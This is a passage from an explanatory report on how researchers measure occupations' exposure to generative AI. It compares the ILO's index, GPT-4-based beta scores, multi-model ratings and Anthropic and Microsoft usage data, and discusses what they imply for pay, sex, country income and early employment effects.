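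Casas and colleagues weight each benchmark by how much attention it receives in the AI literature, so an ability is rated as more exposed when researchers work on it more. Research effort is a plausible early sign of what AI systems will be able to do, but a field can attract many papers without producing a system employers would use.

### The ILO's global index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, rates occupations worldwide. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) measure how far generative AI could automate a task, on a scale from 0, where AI cannot do the task at all, to 1, where it could do the task without a person. This is a stricter standard than halving the time a task takes, since AI can make a lawyer's drafting much faster without being able to finish the contract alone.

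Gmyrek and colleagues first had three LLMs score all 29,753 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations. All three gave clerical work high exposure scores, but their scores for other occupations diverged, so the researchers asked 1,640 employed Poles to rate 35 tasks each from a sample of 2,861. Respondents rated tasks from their own broad occupational group, though not necessarily tasks they did themselves. Experts then reviewed some of the ratings, and the final scores for manual tasks were noticeably lower than the workers' own. Finally, the researchers gave the adjusted scores to an LLM as examples and had it rate the 3,265 tasks in the international classification of occupations.

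Each occupation's score is the plain average of its task scores, because the international classification does not record how often people do each task or how important it is. The researchers sorted occupations into four "gradients" of exposure and two groups below them, using this average and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the task scores are spread around it.

| Group | Average task score | Condition on the spread | Examples |
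|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | 0.6 or more | Average minus SD is at least 0.5 | Data entry clerks, payroll clerks, financial analysts |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Average plus SD is at least 0.5 | Translators, economists, bank tellers |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Average plus SD is at least 0.5 | Graphic designers, systems analysts, shopkeepers |
| Gradient 1 | Below 0.4 | Average plus SD is at least 0.5 | Psychologists, shop assistants, taxi drivers |
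| Minimal exposure | Below 0.5 | Average plus SD is above 0.4 | Chief executives, architects, waiters |
| Not exposed | All other occupations | | Judges, nurses, bricklayers |

Only 13 occupations are in Gradient 4, and most of them are clerical. Even the highest average score, 0.70 for data entry clerks, is well short of full automation.

The exposure categories depend on how much an occupation's task scores vary as well as on their average, which has some odd effects. Car, taxi and van drivers average only 0.28, but their scores vary so much that they fall into Gradient 1 and count as exposed. Lawyers have a higher average, 0.36, but count as minimally exposed because their scores are close together. Gradient 1 also contains shop assistants, cashiers and market traders. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, about one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, but that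 figure includes many people with only a few tasks that AI could do. Gradient 4 accounts for 3.3 percent of employment.

The researchers revised their 2023 version of the index. They lowered the scores for tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments. Some of these scores had reached 0.9, but two years of using the tools had shown that the tasks still needed considerable human effort. They raised the scores for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations, because AI systems could now handle images, audio and video and carry out some multi-step tasks.

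### Scores for twelve occupations

The table compares the ILO's scores with the language-modelling scores, matching occupations by the closest titles in the two lists. The ILO scores run from 0 to 1, while the language-modelling scores are centred roughly on zero, so only the order of the occupations is comparable.

| Occupation | Gmyrek and colleagues: score | Gmyrek and colleagues: group | Felten and colleagues: score |
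|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.59 | Gradient 3 | 1.35 |
| Secretary | 0.58 | Gradient 3 | 1.25 |
| Customer-service agent | 0.58 | Gradient 3 | 1.08 |
| Software developer | 0.53 | Gradient 3 | 0.88 |
| Accountant | 0.51 | Gradient 3 | 1.21 |
| Lawyer | 0.36 | Minimal exposure | 1.45 |
| Secondary school teacher | 0.30 | Not exposed | 1.25 |
| Doctor (general practitioner) | 0.29 | Not exposed | 1.12 |
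| Nurse | 0.25 | Not exposed | 0.27 |
| Electrician | 0.19 | Not exposed | −0.92 |
| Cook | 0.18 | Not exposed | −0.76 |
| Cleaner | 0.12 | Not exposed | −1.09 |

Both measures put translators, secretaries, customer-service agents, developers and accountants far above electricians, cooks and cleaners. They differ on lawyers, teachers and doctors, who use language all day but do few tasks that the ILO's raters thought AI could complete alone. AI can still be useful in jobs that are "not exposed" in the ILO's sense. A chatbot may save a teacher hours every week on worksheets, but the ILO's score for teachers would be low if the teaching itself needs a person.

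The beta scores follow a similar pattern. Among the human ratings, survey researchers have the highest beta at 0.84, followed by writers and authors (0.83), translators (0.82) and public relations specialists (0.81). In GPT-4's ratings, mathematicians rank first at 1.0. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put several of the published measures on a common scale and averaged them. The most exposed broad groups were business and finance, computing and mathematics, sales, and office and administrative support. Office and professional work ranked highest even though the average includes some older measures that give manual work high scores.

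Eloundou and colleagues also examined which skills are associated with a high beta, using O*NET's ratings of how important each skill is in an occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With other skills held constant, going from the bottom of the scale to the top is associated with a beta 0.62 higher for programming and 0.47 higher for writing, but 0.23 lower for science and 0.20 lower for critical thinking.

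The results for science and critical thinking may have been specific to the models of early 2023. Casas and colleagues find that logical reasoning is among the abilities most exposed to the recent surge of AI research, along with comprehension, expression and searching for information. The low scores for manual work seem more likely to hold, at least for language models. But none of these measures was designed to track progress in robotics, so a low score doesn't mean that a job is safe from other machines.

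### Pay and education

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated the correlation between each measure of exposure and median pay. It is 0.54 for the original version of the ability-based measure, 0.42 for beta, 0.28 for the ILO's 2023 scores and 0.27 for Webb's patent scores. The correlation is −0.56 for the probabilities of automation that Frey and Osborne published in the 2010s, which tended to be higher for lower-paid occupations.

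Pay accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in beta between occupations (the square of the 0.42 correlation). Eloundou and colleagues found many low-paid occupations with high exposure and well-paid ones with low exposure. Beta increases with pay over most of the range, then falls slightly in the best-paid occupations.

Exposure follows a similar curve as educational requirements rise. O*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the preparation they require. In the human ratings, the average beta is 0.06 in the lowest zone, which includes dishwashers, and 0.16 in the next, which includes customer service representatives. It is 0.26 for occupations that usually need vocational training or a two-year degree, such as electrician and medical assistant. It reaches 0.47 in occupations that typically need a bachelor's degree, such as database administrator, and falls to 0.43 in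 those that need a master's degree or more, such as lawyer and pharmacist. In the bachelor's zone, 34.5 percent of workers are in occupations with a beta above 0.5, compared with none in the lowest zone.

Eloundou and colleagues found high exposure among workers with some college education but no degree, unlike workers in the lower job zones.

The link with pay also depends on what the raters had to judge. Measures that count any use of language or any time saved give higher scores to well-paid professions, where people read and write a great deal. The ILO's index is based on which tasks AI could do without a person, and its top group consists mostly of clerks, who usually earn less than the lawyers and managers they work for. A high score on this index is therefore closer to what workers fear when they say AI could replace them.

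### Sex and country income

Women are more exposed than men, mainly because they are more likely to hold clerical jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that 4.7 percent of women's jobs worldwide are in Gradient 4, the most exposed group, compared with 2.4 percent of men's. In high-income countries, the figures are 9.6 and 3.5 percent. Across all four gradients, 41 percent of women's jobs and 28 percent of men's in these countries have some exposure.

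Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a study by Nurski and Ruer, who found that women are more exposed to language models and men to AI that generates images. Nurski and Ruer also found higher exposure among workers aged 25 to 44, city residents and people who mostly work from home.

About 34 percent of workers in high-income countries are in one of the ILO's four exposure gradients, compared with 11 percent in low-income countries. The difference in exposure between men and women is smaller in poorer countries, which have fewer of the clerical and financial jobs that fill the top two gradients.

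Because the ILO gives each occupation the same score everywhere, all of this difference comes from the kinds of jobs people have. A secretary counts as equally exposed in Malawi and in Norway, even if one of them lacks reliable internet. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit on the employment that could be affected if firms fully adopted the technology, and they name electricity, broadband, digital skills and cost among the obstacles to adoption. Poorer countries may therefore be even less affected than their exposure suggests. They may also benefit less, because the ILO's 2023 study found that they have fewer jobs in which AI could make workers more productive.

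The American scores may not fit jobs in other countries. An IT developer in India, for example, may do quite different work from one in the United States, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note. Researchers can also lose occupations when they translate between national lists. In Denmark, Lund and colleagues report, economists who used the beta scores had to limit their study to occupations that matched cleanly across the two systems.

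## How far the task ratings can be trusted

A beta score depends on which AI system the raters had in mind, who the raters were, how much credit a task gets when it needs extra software, and whether a list of tasks describes a job. Researchers have varied or questioned each of these, and some results change a great deal while others hardly change.

### Scores from 2023

Economists and policy analysts still use the beta scores from 2023. Lund and colleagues collected a sample of studies that build on them, published from 2024 to 2026 by universities, governments, research institutes and AI companies. Mouchel and colleagues think the scores are still used partly because Eloundou and colleagues did not design the exercise to be repeated.

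AI systems have improved a lot in the meantime. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the best models of 2026 score about 26 percent higher than GPT-4 did, according to Lund and colleagues. The index measures test performance, so this doesn't mean that AI can speed up 26 percent more tasks. The change is easier to see in the instructions raters now receive. Mouchel and colleagues asked their raters to imagine a system that plans several steps ahead, browses the web, fills in forms, edits spreadsheets and manages email through the worker's own account.

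The list of tasks is also out of date. O*NET has issued twelve quarterly updates since 2023, adding, dropping and re-rating tasks. It still has no separate occupation for people who label and sort data for training AI systems, many of whom work in poorer countries. Using the list outside the United States adds guesswork. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study of British employment that converted the American scores to British occupation codes, which assumes that jobs with similar titles involve similar work in both countries.

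### Changing the rater

Replacing old task ratings with a newer model's gives scores that depend on which model is used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same O*NET tasks and Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, a 3.6-fold difference. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of task labels, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026).

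The models differ even more on how many occupations are at high risk. One put the share at 3 percent and another at 51 percent, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study. GPT-4 gave economists an exposure score of 10 percent, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent, the Financial Times reports in *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* Claude also rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini gave them a much lower score.

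The models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Claude rated managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini gave them very low scores. It isn't obvious what it would mean to halve the time spent giving instructions to a team. A rater will say it's possible when thinking of written instructions, but not when thinking of a conversation.

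Newer models may give higher scores because they have information about recent AI systems that GPT-4 lacked. GPT-5's scores were about twice as high as GPT-4's on average, and some of that increase could be accurate. But newer information cannot explain why Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, both released in 2025, were at opposite ends of the range. Yin and her co-authors also object that the method is circular because it uses AI to rate how exposed tasks are to AI.

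Even a single model can label the same task inconsistently. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that more than 20 percent of labels changed when they varied only the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. When they gave the model news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace along with each task, the same change altered fewer than 1.6 percent of labels.

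The choice of rater also affects the results of employment studies. Yin and colleagues put each model's scores into the same difference-in-differences analysis. With data on individuals, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. With data on counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment and another's gave an insignificant rise. The employment data were the same each time, so a study that relies on one model's ratings could report either result, depending on the model.

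Other rubrics have produced much better agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* asked how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. Three models released in 2026 gave occupation scores that correlated at about 0.97, with similar averages. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) had fourteen models rate Chinese job advertisements, and their agreement on exposure to LLMs was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The time-halving question may therefore be a bigger problem than the use of AI models as raters, because it makes a rater guess how long a task takes and what software someone could build. However, these studies also used different models, which could explain some of the difference in agreement.

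### Credit for software that does not exist yet

The hypothetical lawyer's file search needs extra software. The lawyer's score is 0.4 + 0.3 × the credit given for that task, which comes to 0.40 with no credit, 0.55 with beta's half credit and 0.70 with full credit. Many studies count an occupation as exposed if it scores above 0.5, which the lawyer does only if the credit is more than one third.

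Mouchel and colleagues worked out how this choice affects results for the whole American workforce. They used seven AI models that anyone can download and run to rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O*NET. Each model received up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with survey facts about the occupation, such as how often workers talk face to face and how much responsibility they have for other people's safety. It had to divide the task into two to five smaller steps and base its label on the steps that take up most of the time. The researchers then averaged the seven ratings. In a second version, they weighted the models to bring the combined score closer to records of what people use Claude for.

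The table shows how many American workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or images | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Mouchel and colleagues, equal weights | Mouchel and colleagues, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (as in beta) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
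| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

GPT-4's ratings alone give anywhere from 5.5 million to 74.1 million exposed workers, or about 4 to 57 percent of the workforce in these data, depending on how much credit is given to tasks that need something extra. The totals from the new ratings vary less because only 12 to 24 percent of tasks fall in the two classes that need something extra, compared with 41 percent in GPT-4's ratings. Six of the seven models also put more tasks in the class that a chatbot can speed up by itself. Whether exposure has gone up or down since 2023 therefore depends on the credit, since the new ratings give more exposed workers than the old ones with no credit and far fewer with full credit.

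Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit an index should give to software that nobody has built, because the answer depends on what the index is for. That seems correct for a general-purpose index, but a particular reader may have good reasons to choose an amount. Someone deciding how many retraining places to fund next year should give such software little credit, while a student choosing a career that will last forty years should give it a good deal more.

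Missing software is an obstacle today. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, simulated workers doing each task with a chatbot and estimated the time saved at each step. Apart from limits built into chatbots, such as having no body, the main barriers to larger savings were privacy rules and companies' internal systems.

The supporting material affected the results almost as much as the credit did. When the same seven models rated the tasks without the passages, the survey facts and the step-by-step procedure, 69 million workers were in occupations that scored above 0.5, compared with 39 million when the models had all three. Mouchel and colleagues added and removed the three together, so their results don't show which one made the difference.

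Some occupations' scores changed a lot between GPT-4's ratings and the version adjusted to Claude use. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. The drop for court reporters is surprising, because their job consists largely of turning speech into text.

The new scores may not be better than the old ones. Nobody with experience of the occupations has checked the labels. The seven models are fairly small and had to judge what much larger systems can do, which may have made them cautious. The adjustment to Claude use is also flawed. About 92 percent of the tasks had no recorded use, so the lowest scores matched the records best, and the most conservative model received half of the total weight.

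### Predicting unemployment

Exposure scores would be more convincing if they had predicted who lost work in the past. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested this with monthly records of unemployment benefits from every US state between 2010 and 2020, which give each recipient's last occupation. They calculated unemployment risk for each broad occupational group, state and month by dividing the number of people on benefits by the number on benefits plus the number in work. If 5,000 former office workers in a state claimed benefits and 95,000 people there had office jobs, the unemployment risk for office work was 5 percent.

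A comparison of about a decade of occupational exposure scores found that they agreed poorly. The scores included Webb's patent measure, an early ability-based measure from Felten and colleagues, and the LLM exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. On average, one score explained about 11 percent of the variation in another, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.33, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

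No single score predicted unemployment risk well. In an earlier draft, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) found that the best one explained 10.7 percent of the variation across occupations, states and months, though that draft did not include the LLM scores. In the published study, a combination of scores explained 29.8 percent. Adding this combination to a model that already accounted for education, skills, season and state raised the share explained by 18 percentage points, to 75.5 percent. Frank and colleagues conclude that different scores capture different kinds of exposure, and that anyone who uses only one will misjudge AI's effect on work.

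The case for combining scores is weaker than these percentages suggest. The unemployment data distinguish only about two dozen broad occupational groups, and an occupation's scores do not change from month to month, so several scores together can partly just identify the group. Construction workers, for example, have high unemployment risk for reasons that have little to do with AI, and a combination of scores that happens to single out construction will still predict it. The data also end in 2020, before ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether the beta score predicts job losses from generative AI.

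Beta alone also does poorly when tested against the US government's employment projections. Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?* that Massenkoff and McCrory found a link only when they combined beta with records of how people use Claude, and those records have biases of their own.

### Jobs as lists of tasks

All the task ratings assume that a job is the sum of the tasks on its list. Eloundou and colleagues were unsure whether tasks can fully describe an occupation, since a list may leave out skills that a competent worker needs but nobody writes down. If the breakdown is wrong for most work, they wrote, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

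Much of a lawyer's work would be hard to put on a list of tasks, such as sensing that a client is hiding something or knowing which argument will annoy a particular judge. Clients also pay for someone who will take responsibility if the advice is wrong. If AI can't speed up this unlisted work, the score is too high. Suppose it takes up a fifth of the hypothetical lawyer's week, and the listed tasks share the other four-fifths in the same proportions as before. The beta then falls from 0.55 to 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, and the lawyer no longer counts as highly exposed.

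Lund and colleagues think the work of Yin and colleagues supports this criticism. The models agreed on purely physical and purely linguistic jobs, where a task list probably captures most of the work, and disagreed on supervisors and on jobs that combine different kinds of work. This fits the idea that judgement and personal relationships make a job hard to rate, but the rubric's vague wording would produce the same pattern.

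The order of the tasks matters too. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Demirer and colleagues in which AI takes over consecutive steps. Suppose preparing a case file has five equal steps and AI can do three of them. If they are the first three, a paralegal can leave them to the software and start at step four. If they are the first, third and fifth, the paralegal has to keep taking the work back and checking it. The exposure is 60 percent in both cases, but the firm could gain much more in the first case.

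An occupation's score also hides differences between the people in it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) built an exposure measure from job postings, which describe particular positions. Averaged by occupation, the measure matched the 2023 scores closely, but it differed between junior and senior positions in the same occupation and changed over time. O*NET has a single task list for accountants, so a new hire and someone with twenty years' experience get the same beta score.

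Task ratings can still be useful despite these objections. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* accepts them as a research tool, but warns that they depend on assumptions, including how researchers split jobs into tasks and whether a chatbot can judge its own abilities. Rating whole occupations would not avoid the problem of unlisted work and would make the assumptions harder to check.

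### Rankings and adoption

The ranking of occupations is more stable than the level of their scores. Across 923 occupations, the rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to Claude use is 0.91. It stays between 0.86 and 0.92 as long as tasks that need extra software get at least a quarter of the full credit. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) found that scores from GPT-4 and GPT-5 each correlated at 0.96 with a corrected score based on five sources, while Webb's patent scores correlated at only 0.07. Professional and clerical jobs were at the top and physical jobs at the bottom.

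Northwestern University's article quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", which seems to contradict this. The two comparisons may measure different things. In her article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the results in terms of "high direct exposure", which suggests a measure that counts only tasks a chatbot can do alone. When Mouchel and colleagues counted only those tasks, their rank correlation fell to 0.54. If this is right, the steady rankings depend on giving some credit for tasks a chatbot could do only with added software, which may never be built.

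The link between exposure and pay also holds. Mouchel and colleagues found that the best-paid fifth of workers had higher average exposure than the worst-paid fifth in every version of the index. The ratio was 2.8 in GPT-4's ratings and reached 4.9 in the version adjusted to Claude use, so the new methods make exposure look even more concentrated among well-paid workers. Some of the increase probably reflects who uses Claude.

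The scores also give some indication of who adopts AI. Across 756 occupations, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with Claude use as Anthropic measures it. Part of that correlation arises because Anthropic's measure counts use only for tasks that GPT-4 had already given at least half a point. Among those tasks, GPT-4's ratings barely predicted which ones had recorded use. When a task with recorded use was paired with one without, the used task had the higher rating only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. With the seven-model ratings, the used task ranked higher 64 to 67 percent of the time.

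Survey evidence supports the same conclusion and does not depend on one company's records. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of workers about their use of AI and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption. Workers' own wishes may account for part of the rest. Lund and colleagues cite a study of 844 tasks, with input from 1,500 workers, which found that workers did not want some tasks automated, regardless of what AI could do.

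The broad pattern is therefore fairly reliable. Generative AI can speed up more of the work in offices and professions than in manual jobs, and people in more exposed occupations are more likely to use it. The claim that 19 percent of workers have at least half their tasks exposed is much less reliable, because other defensible scoring rules give figures from about 4 to 57 percent. Comparisons between two professional jobs are less reliable still when they rest on one model's ratings. An accountant could look highly exposed or not very exposed depending on whether Claude or Gemini rated the job. Yin told the *Wall Street Journal* that she would not change her job, or her child's choice of degree, because of a single measure.

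## Records of AI use: where the technology is applied

Task ratings estimate what AI could speed up. Anthropic and Microsoft have also scored occupations using records of what people ask their AI systems to do. These scores depend less on guesses about time savings, but each describes one company's customers over a few months.

### Observed exposure

Anthropic published its measure of observed exposure in March 2026. Massenkoff and McCrory developed it to find out which of the tasks an LLM could speed up were already appearing in work done with Claude, especially in automated form. They used records from August and November 2025 of chats on Claude's website and traffic through its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

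A task from O*NET counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use and if the 2023 ratings call it feasible, meaning that it earned at least half a point. Mouchel and colleagues give the rule for a task's score, r, in symbols:

r = 1[u ≥ 100] × 1[β ≥ 0.5] × α

Here u is the number of recorded work uses and β is the task's 2023 rating. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The factor α is 0.5 when all the use is complementary and 1 when all of it is automating. An occupation's observed exposure, R, is the average of its task scores, weighted by w, the share of working time each task takes:

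R = sum of (w × r) ÷ sum of w

Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate the working-time shares.

Suppose the records contain plenty of legal drafting, 30 percent of it automated. If α rises linearly with that share, drafting, which takes 40 percent of the hypothetical lawyer's time, scores 0.65 and adds 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26 to the total. Attending court scores zero. Searching the files is feasible, but it also scores zero if nobody has connected Claude to them, because it then has no recorded use. The lawyer's observed exposure is therefore 0.26, less than half the beta score of 0.55. If law firms later installed software that had Claude search their files unsupervised, searching, which takes 30 percent of the time, would score 1 and the total would rise to 0.56.

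The threshold of 100 uses is low, about one in 40,000 of those recorded, and further use does not raise the score. Computer programmers score 75 percent because the tasks that fill most of their day each appear in the records at least 100 times, and much of that use is automated. The score does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of American programming. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involved a judgement call, but report that other reasonable choices left the ranking of occupations almost unchanged.

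### The most exposed occupations

The table lists ten occupations with high observed exposure, which Mouchel and colleagues compared with the 2023 beta scores.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | 2023 beta score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 95.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 89.3% |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | 61.8% |
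| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% | 52.5% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 63.6% | 87.5% |
| Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing (non-technical) | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Database architects | 57.9% | 91.1% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57.2% | 46.2% |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 51.9% | 87.7% |

Customer service representatives rank eighth in this list by beta but second by observed exposure. *Learning curves*, Anthropic's March 2026 report on Claude use, explains that companies automate support for payment and billing problems through the API. Software testers rank fourth by beta but last by observed exposure.

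Five of the ten occupations have higher observed exposure than beta scores, which seems odd for a measure of how much of AI's potential people are using. This is probably because tasks that need extra software get only half credit in beta, but can get full credit in observed exposure once someone has built the software and runs it without supervision. The two scores also weight tasks differently.

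Thirty percent of American workers are in occupations with no observed exposure to AI, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Workers in the most exposed quarter earn 47 percent more on average than these unexposed workers and are 16 percentage points more likely to be women. About 17 percent of the most exposed workers have a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed.

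### The gap between ratings and use

In computing and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings put 94 percent of tasks within reach of an LLM, but observed exposure is 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest reasons for such gaps, including legal limits, the need for particular software, and the time people spend checking results. Authorising drug refills, for example, has the top score in the 2023 ratings, but they found no sign that people use Claude for it.

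Part of the gap comes from the scoring. If people used Claude for every feasible computing task, but only to help them, observed exposure would be only 47 percent. The 33 percent therefore doesn't show that people do two-thirds of feasible computing tasks without Claude.

*Learning curves* reports that for about 49 percent of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared in Claude's records at some time by February 2026, almost the same share as three months earlier. A single appearance of a task is weak evidence of how many people in the job use AI.

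### Early employment findings

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap has risen only slightly since ChatGPT's release, and the rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They got similar results with other cut-offs for "most exposed" and with records of unemployment benefits.

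Their comparison could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would detect what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. It could easily miss a rise from 3 to 3.5 percent, which would put another one in every 200 workers in the group out of a job.

The results for hiring were less reassuring. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started jobs in less exposed occupations stayed at about 2 percent a month, while the share who started jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, young people started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a fall that is only just statistically significant. The study found no such fall among workers over 25. Some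 of the young people who did not start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, taken different jobs or returned to education. Surveys also often record job changes inaccurately, so payroll records allow a better test.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slightly less job growth between 2024 and 2034 in occupations with higher observed exposure, with a difference of 0.6 points for every ten points of exposure. This is weak support for the measure, since the government's forecasters could share the same expectations about AI.

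### Microsoft's applicability scores

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) scores occupations using 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. It matches the conversations with 332 work activities that O*NET lists across occupations, such as editing documents or responding to customer inquiries. A conversation can therefore count toward every occupation that involves the matched activity, whatever the user's own job.

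One study classified what the user wanted separately from what the chatbot did. If someone asks for help with a broken computer, the user is resolving a computer problem and the chatbot is advising someone on technology, as a support worker would. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's activities and the chatbot's did not overlap at all.

For each side, the applicability score of an occupation is a sum over its activities:

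score = sum of (common enough, 1 or 0) × (completion rate) × (scope) × (weight in the occupation)

An activity is common enough if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of use. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which an LLM judged that the chatbot finished what the user wanted. Scope is the share in which the chatbot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Tomlinson and colleagues then average the scores for the two sides.

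Suppose a job consists of two equally important activities, and people use Copilot for only one of them. If Copilot completes that activity 80 percent of the time and covers enough of it in half of the conversations, the job's score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Multiplying these fractions keeps scores low, so they are useful mainly for comparing occupations.

Media and communication workers had the highest score, 0.38, followed by sales representatives in services (0.35) and information and record clerks (0.33). Forestry workers had the lowest, 0.03. When weighted by employment, the scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings. Their correlation with pay was only 0.13, which may differ from earlier findings partly because earlier studies often did not weight occupations by size. Sales and clerical workers, who are numerous and not especially well paid, have high scores.

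Tomlinson and colleagues cite cash machines as an example of automation that did not cut employment. The machines took over a core part of bank tellers' work, but the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the applicability scores in its own categories of AI exposure.

### Twelve occupations ranked by use

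The next table ranks the twelve occupations from the earlier comparison of task ratings. The first two columns use the ability-based language-modelling scores and the ILO's index. The last two use the Copilot score of each occupation's broad group, so doctors and nurses share a score.

| Occupation | Rank by abilities | Rank by ILO index | Rank by Copilot use | Copilot score of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
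| Translator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Customer-service agent | 7 | 2= | 2 | 0.33 |
| Software developer | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Secretary | 3= | 2= | 4 | 0.24 |
| Accountant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Secondary school teacher | 3= | 7 | 6 | 0.18 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.17 |
| Cook | 10 | 11 | 8 | 0.15 |
| Doctor | 6 | 8 | 9= | 0.13 |
| Nurse | 9 | 9 | 9= | 0.13 |
| Cleaner | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.08 |
| Electrician | 11 | 10 | 12 | 0.07 |

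Lawyers fall from first place in the ability-based ranking to seventh in the Copilot ranking, while customer-service agents and developers rise by five places each. The Copilot ranking is much closer to the ILO's, which is based on whether AI could do tasks without a person. Anthropic's records also put customer service and programming near the top.

Cooks rank above doctors and nurses in the Copilot data but have no observed exposure in Anthropic's. Anthropic counts only work-related use, whereas Copilot is a consumer chatbot, and people asking for help with dinner may have raised the cooks' score. Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, score 0.06 in the Copilot data, lower than construction workers, although paralegals rank high in the index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to Claude use. The Copilot score is most likely low because few people prepared court filings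 with a free chatbot in 2024.

### Handing work over or getting help

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns, two automating and three complementary. In the automating patterns, the person gives an order, such as "translate this document", or only passes back corrections until the result is right. In the complementary patterns, the person works on the task with Claude, asks it to check finished work, or uses it to learn. Complementary use accounted for 52 percent of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

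API traffic is far more automated, since software sends most of the requests and nobody reads each answer. The automated share of API traffic fell sharply between November and February, which PPC Land attributes to a shift in how workflows are classified. Programmers have also been moving from the website to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small requests.

The product people use affects the split, even for the same kind of work. In its June report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that the typical conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in Claude's chat and Cowork apps, but a single instruction in Claude Code. A shift towards agents would therefore make work look more automated even if people's occupations and tasks stayed the same.

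### What Claude users report

Anthropic also surveyed its users and, for about 9,700 of them, linked the answers to records of their Claude use in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and in most occupations their estimates were higher than observed exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Estimates of how much AI can do now were about ten points higher among people in their first year of work than among those with at least 15 years' experience.

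Ten percent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year. Asked why in their own words, 38 percent of this group mentioned AI, so only about 4 percent of the whole sample expected to lose their jobs and mentioned AI as a reason. Respondents were much more pessimistic about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing a job above 60 percent.

Users who handed over the most work to AI were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. But in the survey by Hartley and colleagues, people who spent more hours using AI at work thought they were more likely to lose their jobs. These results can both be true, because the first concerns how people use AI and the second concerns how many hours they use it. Anthropic could not rule out that the first result arises because people who like AI are more willing to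 delegate to it.

### Whose use the records show

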